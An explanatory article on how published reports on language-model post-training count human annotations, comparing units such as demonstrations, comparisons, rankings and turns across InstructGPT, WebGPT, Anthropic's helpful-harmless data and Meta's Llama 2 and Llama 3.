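# Counts of human annotations in published reports on language model post-training

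## What do post-training reports count?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Post-training is all the training after that. It turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers requests, or into an agent that carries out tasks. People contribute by writing example answers and by comparing, scoring and correcting models' answers. Researchers call these people annotators or labelers, and their contributions annotations. Some developers publish how many annotations they collected for a model.

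The counts in post-training reports are hard to compare because the field has no agreed unit. One developer counts conversations, another counts choices between two responses, and another counts prompts, some of which no annotator saw. Readers need to know what people did at each step of training to interpret a count.

### The pipeline

Most published recipes are variations on three training stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these stages to make InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Every stage needs prompts, the questions and instructions that the model has to answer. OpenAI's annotators wrote a small number of them, and most came from customers already using the company's models. A model can also write new prompts from a few seed examples. A customer's prompt is human writing, but nobody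 commissioned it as an annotation, so developers may or may not count it as human data.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. A response that a person writes for this purpose is called a demonstration. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a response y. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the training objective as maximizing the sum of log π(y | x), the log-probability that the model π gives to each response. This objective doesn't depend on who wrote y, so a stronger model can write the responses instead of a person. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, judges that synthetic data (text or judgments that a model produces) has "largely won" at this stage. The size of an SFT dataset therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many demonstrations it contains.

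Next comes the reward model, a model that scores responses in place of a person. Writing an ideal answer is slow, and people often find it much easier to compare two candidates, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. So annotators look at responses that a model has produced and do one of three things:

- pick the better of two (a preference comparison);
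- put several in order (a ranking);
- give each response a score of its own (a rating), often on several attributes such as correctness and helpfulness.

The reward model then learns scores r that fit these judgments. For comparisons, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Here too, a model can replace the annotator and pick the better response. Sometimes a program can replace the annotator. In mathematics, for example, a developer can use one to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produces a comparison that no person made.

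The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from a model of human judgments, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People do no labeling in this stage, and Ouyang and colleagues describe their prompts for it as "without any human labels". In newer recipes, a program often computes the reward directly by running a unit test or checking a final answer. People may still supply the task, the reference answer, the test, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading responses to one task.

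Developers usually repeat these stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly update preference data and reward models. A published total may therefore cover every round of collection or only the data used for the final model.

### One conversation, four totals

Two more units, the dialogue and the turn, come from chat. A dialogue is a whole conversation. A turn is either a single message or a pair of user and assistant messages, depending on the report. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) gives the average length of its conversations both ways, as 5.6 pairs of messages or as 11.29 turns, with each message counted as one turn.

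In this invented example, a turn is one user message and the reply to it. A woman asks a model for help with a broken bicycle and sends four messages in all. The model offers two responses to each message. Three annotators separately choose the better response, and the conversation continues with the one most of them preferred. A developer could report this work in any of the following ways.

| Reported total | Unit | Calculation |
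|---|---|---|
| 1 | dialogue | the whole conversation |
| 4 | turns, or compared pairs | one pair of responses per turn |
| 8 | responses that people judged | 4 turns × 2 responses |
| 12 | human judgments | 4 pairs × 3 annotators |

All four totals are correct. The unit is not clear from the number 12 alone, because the woman's four messages and the model's eight responses also add up to 12, and none of those messages is an annotator's judgment. If the three annotators had rated every response instead of comparing pairs, the same conversation would have produced 24 ratings, or 120 scores if they had rated five attributes per response. If they had judged only the final reply, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the conversation would have produced one compared pair and three judgments. Meta split its Llama 3 dialogues into separate examples at each turn,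 so a long conversation counts as several examples.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a real dataset similar to the invented one. Workers hired by the AI company Anthropic wrote a message, saw two responses, chose one and continued the conversation. The base dataset has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and a conversation typically holds about four, which makes roughly 11,000 conversations. The worker who wrote the message was the only judge, so each comparison represents one judgment. But Anthropic kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference, so the workers must have made more than 44,000 choices.

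### Items and judgments

In the table, 4 is an item count, the number of distinct examples, and 12 is a judgment count, the number of separate human decisions about those examples. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) give both kinds of count in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had four workers compare each of 500 pairs of responses, for 2,000 judgments. They also had four workers rate each of the 1,000 responses individually, for 4,000 judgments. The study's human data can be counted as 500 pairs, 1,000 responses or 6,000 judgments.

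When several people judge the same item, the developer usually has to combine their answers before training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step of the pipeline, with majority rule as one option. Developers also discard some judgments. The HelpSteer3-Preference team, for example, required three to five annotators per sample, dropped any sample that an annotator had marked as having no valid response, and kept the three judgments that agreed best. A count of the released data therefore excludes the discarded annotations, though the smaller number may be more relevant to training.

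Ratings and comparisons are also not interchangeable, even when one can be calculated from the other. If an annotator gives response A a 5 and response B a 4, one can infer a preference for A. Bansal and colleagues inferred preferences this way, and for human annotators the results disagreed with direct comparisons of the same pairs in 58% of cases. A developer who converts ratings into pairs and reports the pairs is therefore reporting preferences that people might not have expressed if asked. The terminology is also confusing. Bansal and colleagues call their pairwise choices "rankings", and annotators often record a choice on a numbered scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that such a number looks like a rating although it records a relative judgment.

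### Pairs from a ranking

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time, so a count of pairs would be between 6 times (for four responses) and 36 times (for nine) as large as a count of rankings.

When an annotator ranks four responses, the six pairs derived from that ranking depend on one another. If the annotator ranks A above B, B above C, and C above D, those three pairs determine the other three (A over C, B over D, A over D). Six independent choices could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four responses have only 24 possible orderings. The pairs also share one annotator, one prompt and one sitting. Each response appears in three of the six pairs, so misreading one response can make up to three pairs wrong.

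This caused a reward model at OpenAI to overfit, meaning that it matched its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The full version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the pairs as "very correlated within each labeling task". When the team shuffled them into one dataset as though they were separate examples, the model overfit after a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single unit of training.

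The number of independent comparisons in a ranking depends on the assumed model of how people rank. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, so ranking four responses takes three picks. The chance of each pick is proportional to e^r, where r is the response's score. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, under this model, pairs with no response in common are statistically independent. A ranking of K responses therefore yields K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down, which is two when K = 4 (say A against B and C against D). Even that count may be too high. The paper suggests that the independence may be an artifact of the model, because a person shown several copies of the same two responses is unlikely to judge each pair afresh.

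It is still valid to train on the pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, for reward functions of a simple linear form, the estimate from unpacked pairs converges on the true reward as data accumulate, though with a larger variance than an estimate from whole rankings. But the pair count overstates the human work, while the ranking count understates it, since ordering nine responses takes more effort than choosing between two. Readers don't have to guess at the work involved if a developer publishes the number of rankings together with K, the number of responses in each.

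### Who wrote, judged and checked

"Human-annotated" can mean that people wrote a training example's prompt, wrote its response, judged the response, or checked the work. In the full title of HelpSteer3-Preference, it means that people judged the responses, which came from models such as Gemma and Mistral.

A single dataset can mix human and AI judgments. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained one preference model (its term for a reward model) on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 model-generated comparisons about harmlessness, so people made about 43% of the total. People made none of the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts, had a pool of models write 255,864 responses, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to score each response on four aspects and write a critique of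 it. *UltraFeedback* reports the result both as over a million pieces of feedback and as 340,025 pairs. With four responses per prompt, there were six possible pairs for each, or about 384,000 in total; the shortfall is probably due to tied scores, which don't show a preference. A reader who saw only the largest figure, without the word "AI", could mistake this for one of the biggest human datasets ever collected.

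Checking is the hardest part of the work to find in published totals. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* separates the roles unusually well for a paper on a test dataset. Writers composed the conversations, two or three other professionals reviewed each one, and five annotators judged every continuation that a model proposed. The published total of 153,578 labels covers only the judges' work and leaves out the reviews. Researchers at Anthropic spot-checked the quality of workers' writing rather than their choices, and they did not report the number of checks either.

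### Counts, shares and released data

Developers disclose their human data at three levels of detail. Some give a count. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of models, reports over 1 million human preference comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches, though outsiders cannot check that count.

Other developers give only percentages. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta states that 81.99% of its human comparisons concerned general English and 6.93% concerned coding. Its table of these statistics contains no total, so readers cannot tell from the percentages whether there were a hundred thousand comparisons or ten million.

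Released datasets are the most open level, because anyone can count them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), from a volunteer project, has 161,443 messages in 66,497 conversation trees, with 461,292 quality ratings. Its documentation identifies 8,576 synthetic messages and classes only 10,968 of the trees as complete; 52,159 consist of a single opening prompt. Later users have counted the same data differently. Cui and colleagues list 35,905 conversations and 17,966 pairs. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 22,079 English prompts, and warns that the 84,437 rows of the training file mix user and assistant messages and so "are not prompt counts". These totals differ widely, but anyone can download the files and trace how each was reached. This is impossible for the human preference data behind most models. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released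 all of that data and their methods for collecting it.

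## How much human data did InstructGPT and its contemporaries use?

OpenAI never released the data behind InstructGPT, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives rounded counts of 13k, 33k and 31k training prompts, which are the figures usually cited. The paper's supplement gives exact counts and separates the prompts that annotators wrote from those that users had submitted to OpenAI's models.

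| Stage | Split | Prompts by annotators | Prompts by users | Total | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | training | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | a demonstration |
| SFT | validation | 1,550 | 103 | 1,653 | a demonstration |
| Reward model | training | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | a ranking |
| Reward model | validation | 3,488 | 14,399 | 17,887 | a ranking |
| Reinforcement learning | training | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | nothing |
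| Reinforcement learning | validation | 0 | 16,185 | 16,185 | nothing |

Validation prompts are prompts the developer holds back from training and uses to check the model. The supplement labels the last stage PPO, after proximal policy optimization, the algorithm OpenAI used for it.

InstructGPT's datasets contain 112,801 prompts in total. People wrote demonstrations for 14,378 of them and ranked responses to 51,094, so 65,472 prompts (58%) have human labels. The other 47,329 have no human labels. Of these, 31,144 were training prompts for reinforcement learning, and the model answered each about eight times, producing about 256,000 answers.

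OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 45,932 labeled prompts. Adding 13k, 33k and 31k gives about 77,000, but this is not a correct count of human-labeled data because it includes 31,144 prompts that nobody labeled and omits 19,540 validation prompts that people did label.

Annotators wrote 89% of the SFT prompts but only 20% of the reward model's, and users submitted the rest. OpenAI needed instructions to train the first InstructGPT models, but users of the older GPT-3 models didn't often submit any, so annotators wrote them. Once the early InstructGPT models were available, users supplied most of the prompts for free.

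About 40 contractors did the labeling, an average of roughly 360 demonstrations and 1,280 rankings per person. Usually only one contractor ranked the responses to a given prompt, so the number of ranked prompts is close to the number of rankings the contractors made.

### Several examples from one instruction

The SFT count is higher than the number of separate tasks that annotators thought up, because some of the prompts they wrote were "few-shot" prompts, in which an instruction comes with several solved examples. If an annotator wrote "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and added five tweets, each marked positive or negative, OpenAI would turn this into five training examples. In each one, the model would have to label one of the tweets after being shown the other four with their labels.

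The five examples contain five human answers, but each answer is a single word, and all five examples share an instruction and the same set of tweets. They are much less varied than five prompts from five different users. According to the supplement, this practice is why annotators' prompts outnumber users' prompts so heavily at the SFT stage. The dataset table has no count of distinct instructions, so readers can't correct for the repetition.

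The lengths of the demonstrations fit this explanation. OpenAI measured them in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Demonstrations average 38 tokens for annotators' prompts and 88 for users' prompts. Half of those for annotators' prompts have 18 tokens or fewer. The annotators' prompts themselves are longer than users' prompts, averaging 437 tokens compared with 153, presumably because the solved examples take up so much space.

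Multiplying the average lengths by the counts gives about 620,000 tokens of human-written answers across the SFT training and validation sets. This is roughly 470,000 words, the length of a few novels. Answers to users' prompts make up 11% of the demonstrations but 22% of this text.

### How many pairs the rankings contain

The count for InstructGPT's reward model understates the number of pairwise comparisons because each ranking counts as one item. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 training prompts yield between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs.

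OpenAI doesn't give the average number of responses per ranking, but it says in the supplement that there were an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts. That suggests a figure toward the low end of the range. Five responses per prompt, for example, would make ten pairs per prompt and 332,070 pairs in all. OpenAI must have trained on somewhat fewer pairs than the response counts imply, because it encouraged annotators to mark similar responses as tied and then dropped the tied pairs.

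Annotators also evaluated these responses individually before ranking them. In OpenAI's labeling interface, they gave each response a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. If they scored every response to the training prompts, they produced between 132,828 and 298,863 scores that are not in the dataset table.

### OpenAI's earlier summarization work

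InstructGPT's method came out of earlier OpenAI projects on narrower tasks, where researchers counted annotations differently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had workers pick the best of four possible continuations of a text. They used 5,000 of these choices to make a model write more cheerfully, and another 5,000 to make it write more vividly. Their largest summarization runs used 60,000 each. Each figure is for a single training run, not the whole project, because the team also trained models on other amounts of data.

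Picking the best of four responses ranks it above each of the other three, which settles three of the six possible pairs. The order among the other three remains unknown. A run with 60,000 such choices therefore contains 180,000 pairwise human preferences.

Those 60,000 choices also include repeats, because the team sent 5% of its questions to five people each to measure how often workers agreed. At that rate, 100 questions produce 95 + 25 = 120 answers, so 60,000 answers would cover about 50,000 different questions. The count excludes the test questions that Scale AI, the labeling company, used to find good workers, as well as answers from workers it dropped. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short training run, this uncounted work can easily exceed the labeling that the model needs.

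Collecting more labels did not reliably produce a better model. On the two style tasks, human judges preferred the model trained on 20,000 labels to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time. The team thought data quality was limiting its models. Workers and researchers picked the same response less than half the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by supervising annotators more closely and collecting data in large batches. They report 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of a Reddit post. They usually collected one judgment per comparison because they preferred to use limited annotator time to compare more pairs, although they knew that more judgments per pair would make the labels more reliable. On pairs that several people had judged, taking the most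 common of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The paper also breaks down the training data for each generation of reward model. The rows sum to 10,790 labels for the first, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and 64,709 for the last. The last figure is 123 less than the published total. The sets overlap because the team trained each new reward model on all the data it had collected so far, so adding the four figures would give 164,558, about two and a half times the actual number of labels.

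The demonstrations for this project are harder to classify because people wrote them, but OpenAI didn't commission them. The model learned to summarize from a set of 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. The team held out about 5% of the posts. The set has more than eight times as many human-written demonstrations as InstructGPT's. The preference data also includes these summaries: 28,242 of the final 64,709 comparisons, or 44%, compared a Reddit user's summary with a model's.

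### WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant

An annotation could also take much longer to produce in one project than in another. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. They collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, mostly for questions that Reddit users had asked. Each demonstration was a complete browsing session in which a person ran searches, opened pages, saved quotations and wrote an answer from them.

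Demonstrations took about 15 minutes each and comparisons about 10, so the whole dataset took roughly 5,100 hours of work. Comparisons were slow because annotators had to judge whether the references supported each answer. They could also mark individual claims and rate the answers on several qualities, but training used only the overall verdict and treated "much better" and "better" as the same.

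Nakano and colleagues trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Five of the project's 56 contractors produced about half of all the data, so the comparisons disproportionately reflect those five people's preferences.

Anthropic's dataset from 2022 is much larger. Its base portion of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons has a counterpart of 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, for which workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two further portions:

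- 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons of responses that an earlier preference model had picked out as the best of several;
- 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from models that had already gone through RLHF, which Anthropic kept updating as new data came in.

Altogether that makes 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. All of these figures are rounded to the nearest thousand.

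### Different totals for the same datasets

Meta's Llama 2 paper includes these numbers in a table of public preference datasets, but only one of the four entries below matches the original paper.

| Dataset | Comparisons in its own paper | Comparisons in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | 64,832 | 176,625 |
| WebGPT | 21,548 | 13,333 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | about 118,000 | 122,387 |
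| Anthropic harmlessness | about 44,000 | 43,966 |

Meta's summarization figure is almost three times too high as a measure of the data behind OpenAI's reward model. The public files are larger than the set the paper counts. A copy listed by Baselight, a data platform, has 92,858 comparisons for training and 86,086 for validation, or 178,944 in total. Meta's figure is only 1.3% lower, so Meta probably counted both parts and dropped a small number of rows.

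Stiennon and colleagues said they were releasing evaluation data in addition to the 64,832 comparisons, which may explain much of the validation part. It's less clear why the training part has 28,000 more rows than the paper reports. Some of the extra rows could be repeated judgments of the same pair, since each row in the copy identifies a worker and the team gave some questions to many workers to check their agreement.

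Other papers report different numbers from the same release. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000 comparisons, which is evidently the training part alone. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) gives 117,000 training samples. That is 95% of the 123,169 Reddit posts, so it looks like a count of posts mislabeled as preference data.

Meta's number for WebGPT is too low. Part of the gap may come from the public release, which has about 20,000 comparisons according to the GitHub list *awesome llm human preference datasets*. Ties are the most likely reason for the rest. WebGPT's annotators could rate two answers as equally good, and OpenAI trained on those judgments as 50–50 preferences. Meta converted its data into pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, which can't represent ties. Ties would have to make up about a third of the released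 comparisons to explain the rest of the gap, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Meta's counts for the Anthropic data are close to those in Anthropic's paper. The harmlessness counts agree after rounding, but Meta reports about 4,400 more helpfulness comparisons, which is too many for rounding to explain. The public version of the data includes separate test examples, and Meta may have counted some of them, although the harmlessness count would then probably be higher too.

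The unit is a bigger source of confusion with this dataset. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* describes it as 161,000 conversations, but at about four comparisons per conversation, the actual number is probably nearer 40,000. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes a little over 40,000 training examples each for helpfulness and harmlessness, which matches only the base portion of the dataset.

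### The same work in pairs

Converting each project's preference data into pairs changes which project appears to have the most. The figures below include validation and evaluation data where the developers' published totals include it.

| Project | Published items | What one item is | Pairs it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (largest summarization run) | 60,000 | best of four | 180,000 |
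| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 64,832 | choice between two | 64,832 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 21,548 | choice between two | 21,548 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 51,094 | ranking of four to nine | 306,564 to 1,839,384, before dropping ties |
| Anthropic, 2022 | about 162,000 | choice between two | about 162,000 |

Anthropic's dataset has three times as many items as InstructGPT's, but InstructGPT's probably has more pairs, nearly twice as many even if every ranking had only four responses and there were few ties. Neither count measures effort well, since a ranking takes more work than one comparison but less than comparing each of its pairs separately. How much larger Llama 2's dataset looks than InstructGPT's also depends on whether items or pairs are counted.

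## What did Meta count for Llama 2 and Llama 3?

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. The paper *Llama 2* reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons per demonstration, while InstructGPT had fewer than four rankings per demonstration. A year later, Meta described Llama 3's human data in more detail but left out the totals. The figure people usually cite for Llama 3, "10 million", comes from one sentence in a model card, a short document that developers publish with a model.

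### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

Meta began supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 with public instruction datasets, but found that much of the data lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It then paid outside vendors for new examples, in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. Results improved notably when Meta set aside millions of public examples and trained on the smaller set from vendors. Meta concluded that tens of thousands of examples were enough.

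Meta also compared 180 of the annotators' answers by hand with answers from the model it had just trained. The model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones, which surprised the researchers. They decided that annotators' time would be better spent on comparisons.

Meta checked a number of examples equal to 0.7% of the demonstrations, and its only measure of how the model did was the word "often". This is thin evidence about the model's writing, but Meta changed how it used its annotators because of it. The figure of 27,540 is therefore the number of demonstrations Meta had when it stopped asking for more, and a larger set might still have helped.

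Reviewers approved each annotation before Meta trained on it. They could correct grammar, structure or style themselves, and they sent back answers that needed major changes, so some of this text is the work of more than one person.

After Meta stopped collecting demonstrations, it continued supervised training with a method called rejection sampling. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model selects the best one, and the model is then trained to reproduce it. Only the largest Llama 2 model generated these answers, and the smaller ones were trained on the answers selected from it. Meta got both the prompts and the reward model from its comparison data.

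### What annotators did for each comparison

An annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two different versions of the model and chose one. The annotator also marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used pairs instead of longer rankings mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts.

Each item in Meta's count is therefore one pair. Meta has 28 times as many items as InstructGPT, which had 51,094 rankings. But those rankings contained at least 306,564 pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties, and Meta has less than five times that number. If OpenAI's annotators ranked five responses on average, the ratio is about 2.8.

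The comparisons also contain about 45 million tokens of human-written prompts (1,418,091 prompts averaging 31.4 tokens), compared with roughly 620,000 tokens of human-written answers for InstructGPT. Each comparison has two model-written responses averaging 234 tokens, which gave annotators about 664 million tokens to read.

Meta used the strength of each preference in training. A reward model normally minimizes −log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(r_c − r_r) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. Meta subtracted a margin m inside the brackets:

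loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest level. The reward model therefore had to score two responses further apart when the annotator had seen a clear difference. This raised accuracy on helpfulness comparisons slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

Annotators followed separate guidelines for safety comparisons and added an extra label. In 18% of these comparisons the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta excluded comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the published count may be lower than the number of comparisons annotators made.

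### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches so that annotators judged recent versions of the model. A reward model trained only on older responses can become inaccurate when the assistant's style changes. The running total below is calculated from Meta's weekly figures. Tokens per example include the earlier conversation, the prompt and one response.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example |
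|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 4.0 | 555 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 3.9 | 603 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 3.9 | 653 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 3.7 | 604 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 4.1 | 655 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 3.9 | 662 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 3.6 | 670 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 3.6 | 675 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 3.7 | 724 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 3.8 | 812 |
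| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 3.9 | 817 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 4.2 | 906 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 4.3 | 1,008 |

The last batch is 45 times as large as the first, and the last three make up 45% of the total. Each of those three is larger than Anthropic's whole 2022 dataset of about 162,000 comparisons. Meta says the batches grew because it kept adding annotators and because annotators worked faster as they got used to the task.

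The amount of text in each comparison also grew. The average response went from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, while the average conversation went from 4.4 turns to 4.3. Meta attributes the growth to a deliberate increase in multi-turn conversations, but by its own figures that explains only a small part of it. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, so a comparison in the last batch probably took more work than one in the first.

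For Llama 3, annotators judged a pair of responses at every turn, and Meta calls the Llama 2 procedure similar. If Llama 2's annotators also judged a pair at every turn, with an average of 3.9 turns per dialogue, its 1,418,091 comparisons would come from only about 364,000 conversations.

### More comparisons, but closer ones

As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between their responses. Over the 14 weeks, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" judgments rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" judgments fell. Meta shows this in a chart but doesn't give the percentages. Because the later batches are much larger, they have the most influence on the mix of judgments in the full dataset.

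Close judgments are much harder for a reward model to predict. On helpfulness comparisons that Meta held back for testing, its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Annotators also agreed with one another less often when the responses were similar. A million comparisons from the end of the project therefore probably contain less usable information about people's preferences than a million clear choices.

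Meta trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the weekly data, and their accuracy had not levelled off by the end. Meta took this as a sign that more annotation would improve the models further. Extra labels had helped little in OpenAI's 2019 experiments on style, but those labels were noisier and the task was much narrower.

Meta's result doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of newer ones. Each new batch added comparisons and also contained harder prompts and responses from newer models. An equally large batch with easier prompts and older models' responses might have helped less.

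### Meta's data and the public datasets

The Llama 2 paper also gives a larger total of 2,919,326 comparisons. Meta's own data accounts for 49%, and the rest comes from seven public datasets, including the OpenAI and Anthropic data. The rows in Meta's table add up to 2,920,903, which is 1,577 more than the printed total, and Meta doesn't explain the difference.

About three quarters of the public comparisons come from votes by website users, not from commissioned annotations. The largest set has 1,038,480 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset adds 74,882 pairs from Reddit. Another 33,139 comparisons are in a set named "Synthetic GPT-J", after a language model.

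Meta first used the public data to train reward models while its own annotators were getting started. It kept the data because it saw no harm from it and thought the extra variety might stop the assistant from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

Meta trained neither of its two final reward models on the whole pool. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the other data. The safety model used all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mix. So 2.9 million is the number of comparisons Meta had available, and 1,418,091 is the better count of those it asked people to make.

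### Llama 3's percentages

Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 divides both its preference data and its SFT data by subject. The paper's results are for the Llama 3.1 models, which came out the same day and which Meta calls Llama 3 for short. The table below combines the two breakdowns.

| Subject | Share of human comparisons | Turns per dialogue, comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|---|
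| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 | 52.66% |
| Coding | 6.93% | 3.2 | 14.89% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 | 21.19% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 | 3.01% |
| Exam-like questions | no such category | no such category | 8.14% |
| Long context | no such category | no such category | 0.11% |

Meta counted each turn of a conversation as a separate human comparison, so longer conversations produced more comparisons. General English conversations were the longest. They made up 82% of the comparisons, but dividing each category's share by its average number of turns suggests that they made up about 70% of the conversations.

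That estimate works less well for tool use, where annotators judged individual messages. To answer one question, a model might call a search engine, read the results, run some code and then write a reply. Annotators compared two candidate messages at each step, or edited one if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from the chosen or edited message. A single turn could therefore produce several human judgments, though annotators could not rank or edit the tools' output.

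Meta repeated its training procedure in six rounds, collecting new comparisons in each. As OpenAI did in its summarization project, Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data available at the time, so the training sets overlap and their sizes can't be added together.

Meta trained the assistant itself on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses directly, without a reward model. Meta mainly used the newest batches for this stage, because their responses were closest to what the current model would write. It used the reward model mainly to choose responses for SFT.

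### Edits and weak preferences

Llama 3's annotators, unlike Llama 2's, could improve the response they chose, either by rewriting it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the result as a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

A ranking of three responses contains three pairs, but the annotator compared only two of the responses. The edited response is ranked first because someone meant to improve it, and no separate judge has to confirm that it is better. The model produced some of the revisions, so it's unclear how much of the edited text is human writing. Meta says that "a portion" of the data has three responses but gives no percentage. Depending on the unit, one edited sample could count as one choice, one edit, one ranking, three pairs or three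 responses.

Annotators again marked the strength of each preference on four levels. This time Meta trained only on pairs marked at the two strongest levels, "significantly better" and "better". It also dropped the margin from the reward model's loss, because the margin helped less as the dataset grew.

Those discards could be a large part of the work, because near-ties had become much more common during the Llama 2 project and Llama 3's annotators were comparing stronger models. Meta describes its percentages as covering the preference annotations "that we use for Llama 3 training", which suggests that they exclude the weaker judgments. If so, even if Meta published a total for that table, it would understate the number of choices people made.

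### Who wrote the SFT data

Llama 3's SFT data came mostly from models. Meta names three main sources: responses chosen by rejection sampling, synthetic data for particular skills, and "small amounts of human-curated data".

The first source pairs prompts written by annotators with model-generated responses. Meta generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The same prompt could therefore appear in the preference data with two responses that an annotator had compared, and again in the SFT data with a response that no annotator had seen. Adding the sizes of the two datasets would count the prompt twice.

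For programming, Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples with three methods:

- About one million came from a process in which Llama 3 wrote a programming problem, a solution and tests. If the solution failed, the model tried to correct it, and Meta kept only dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.
- About 1.2 million involved explaining, documenting or debugging existing code. The model then tried to recreate the original code from its own explanation, which gave Meta a way to check quality.
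- The remaining half million or so presumably came mostly from the third method, which translated code from common programming languages into less common ones.

Human annotations by linguists and native speakers made up 2.4% of the multilingual data. Another 44.2% came from existing language-processing datasets, 34.6% was translated reasoning data, and 18.8% was rejection-sampled responses to human prompts. Multilingual examples were 3.01% of the SFT mix, so if both percentages describe the same mix, human-annotated multilingual examples were about 0.07% of the whole.

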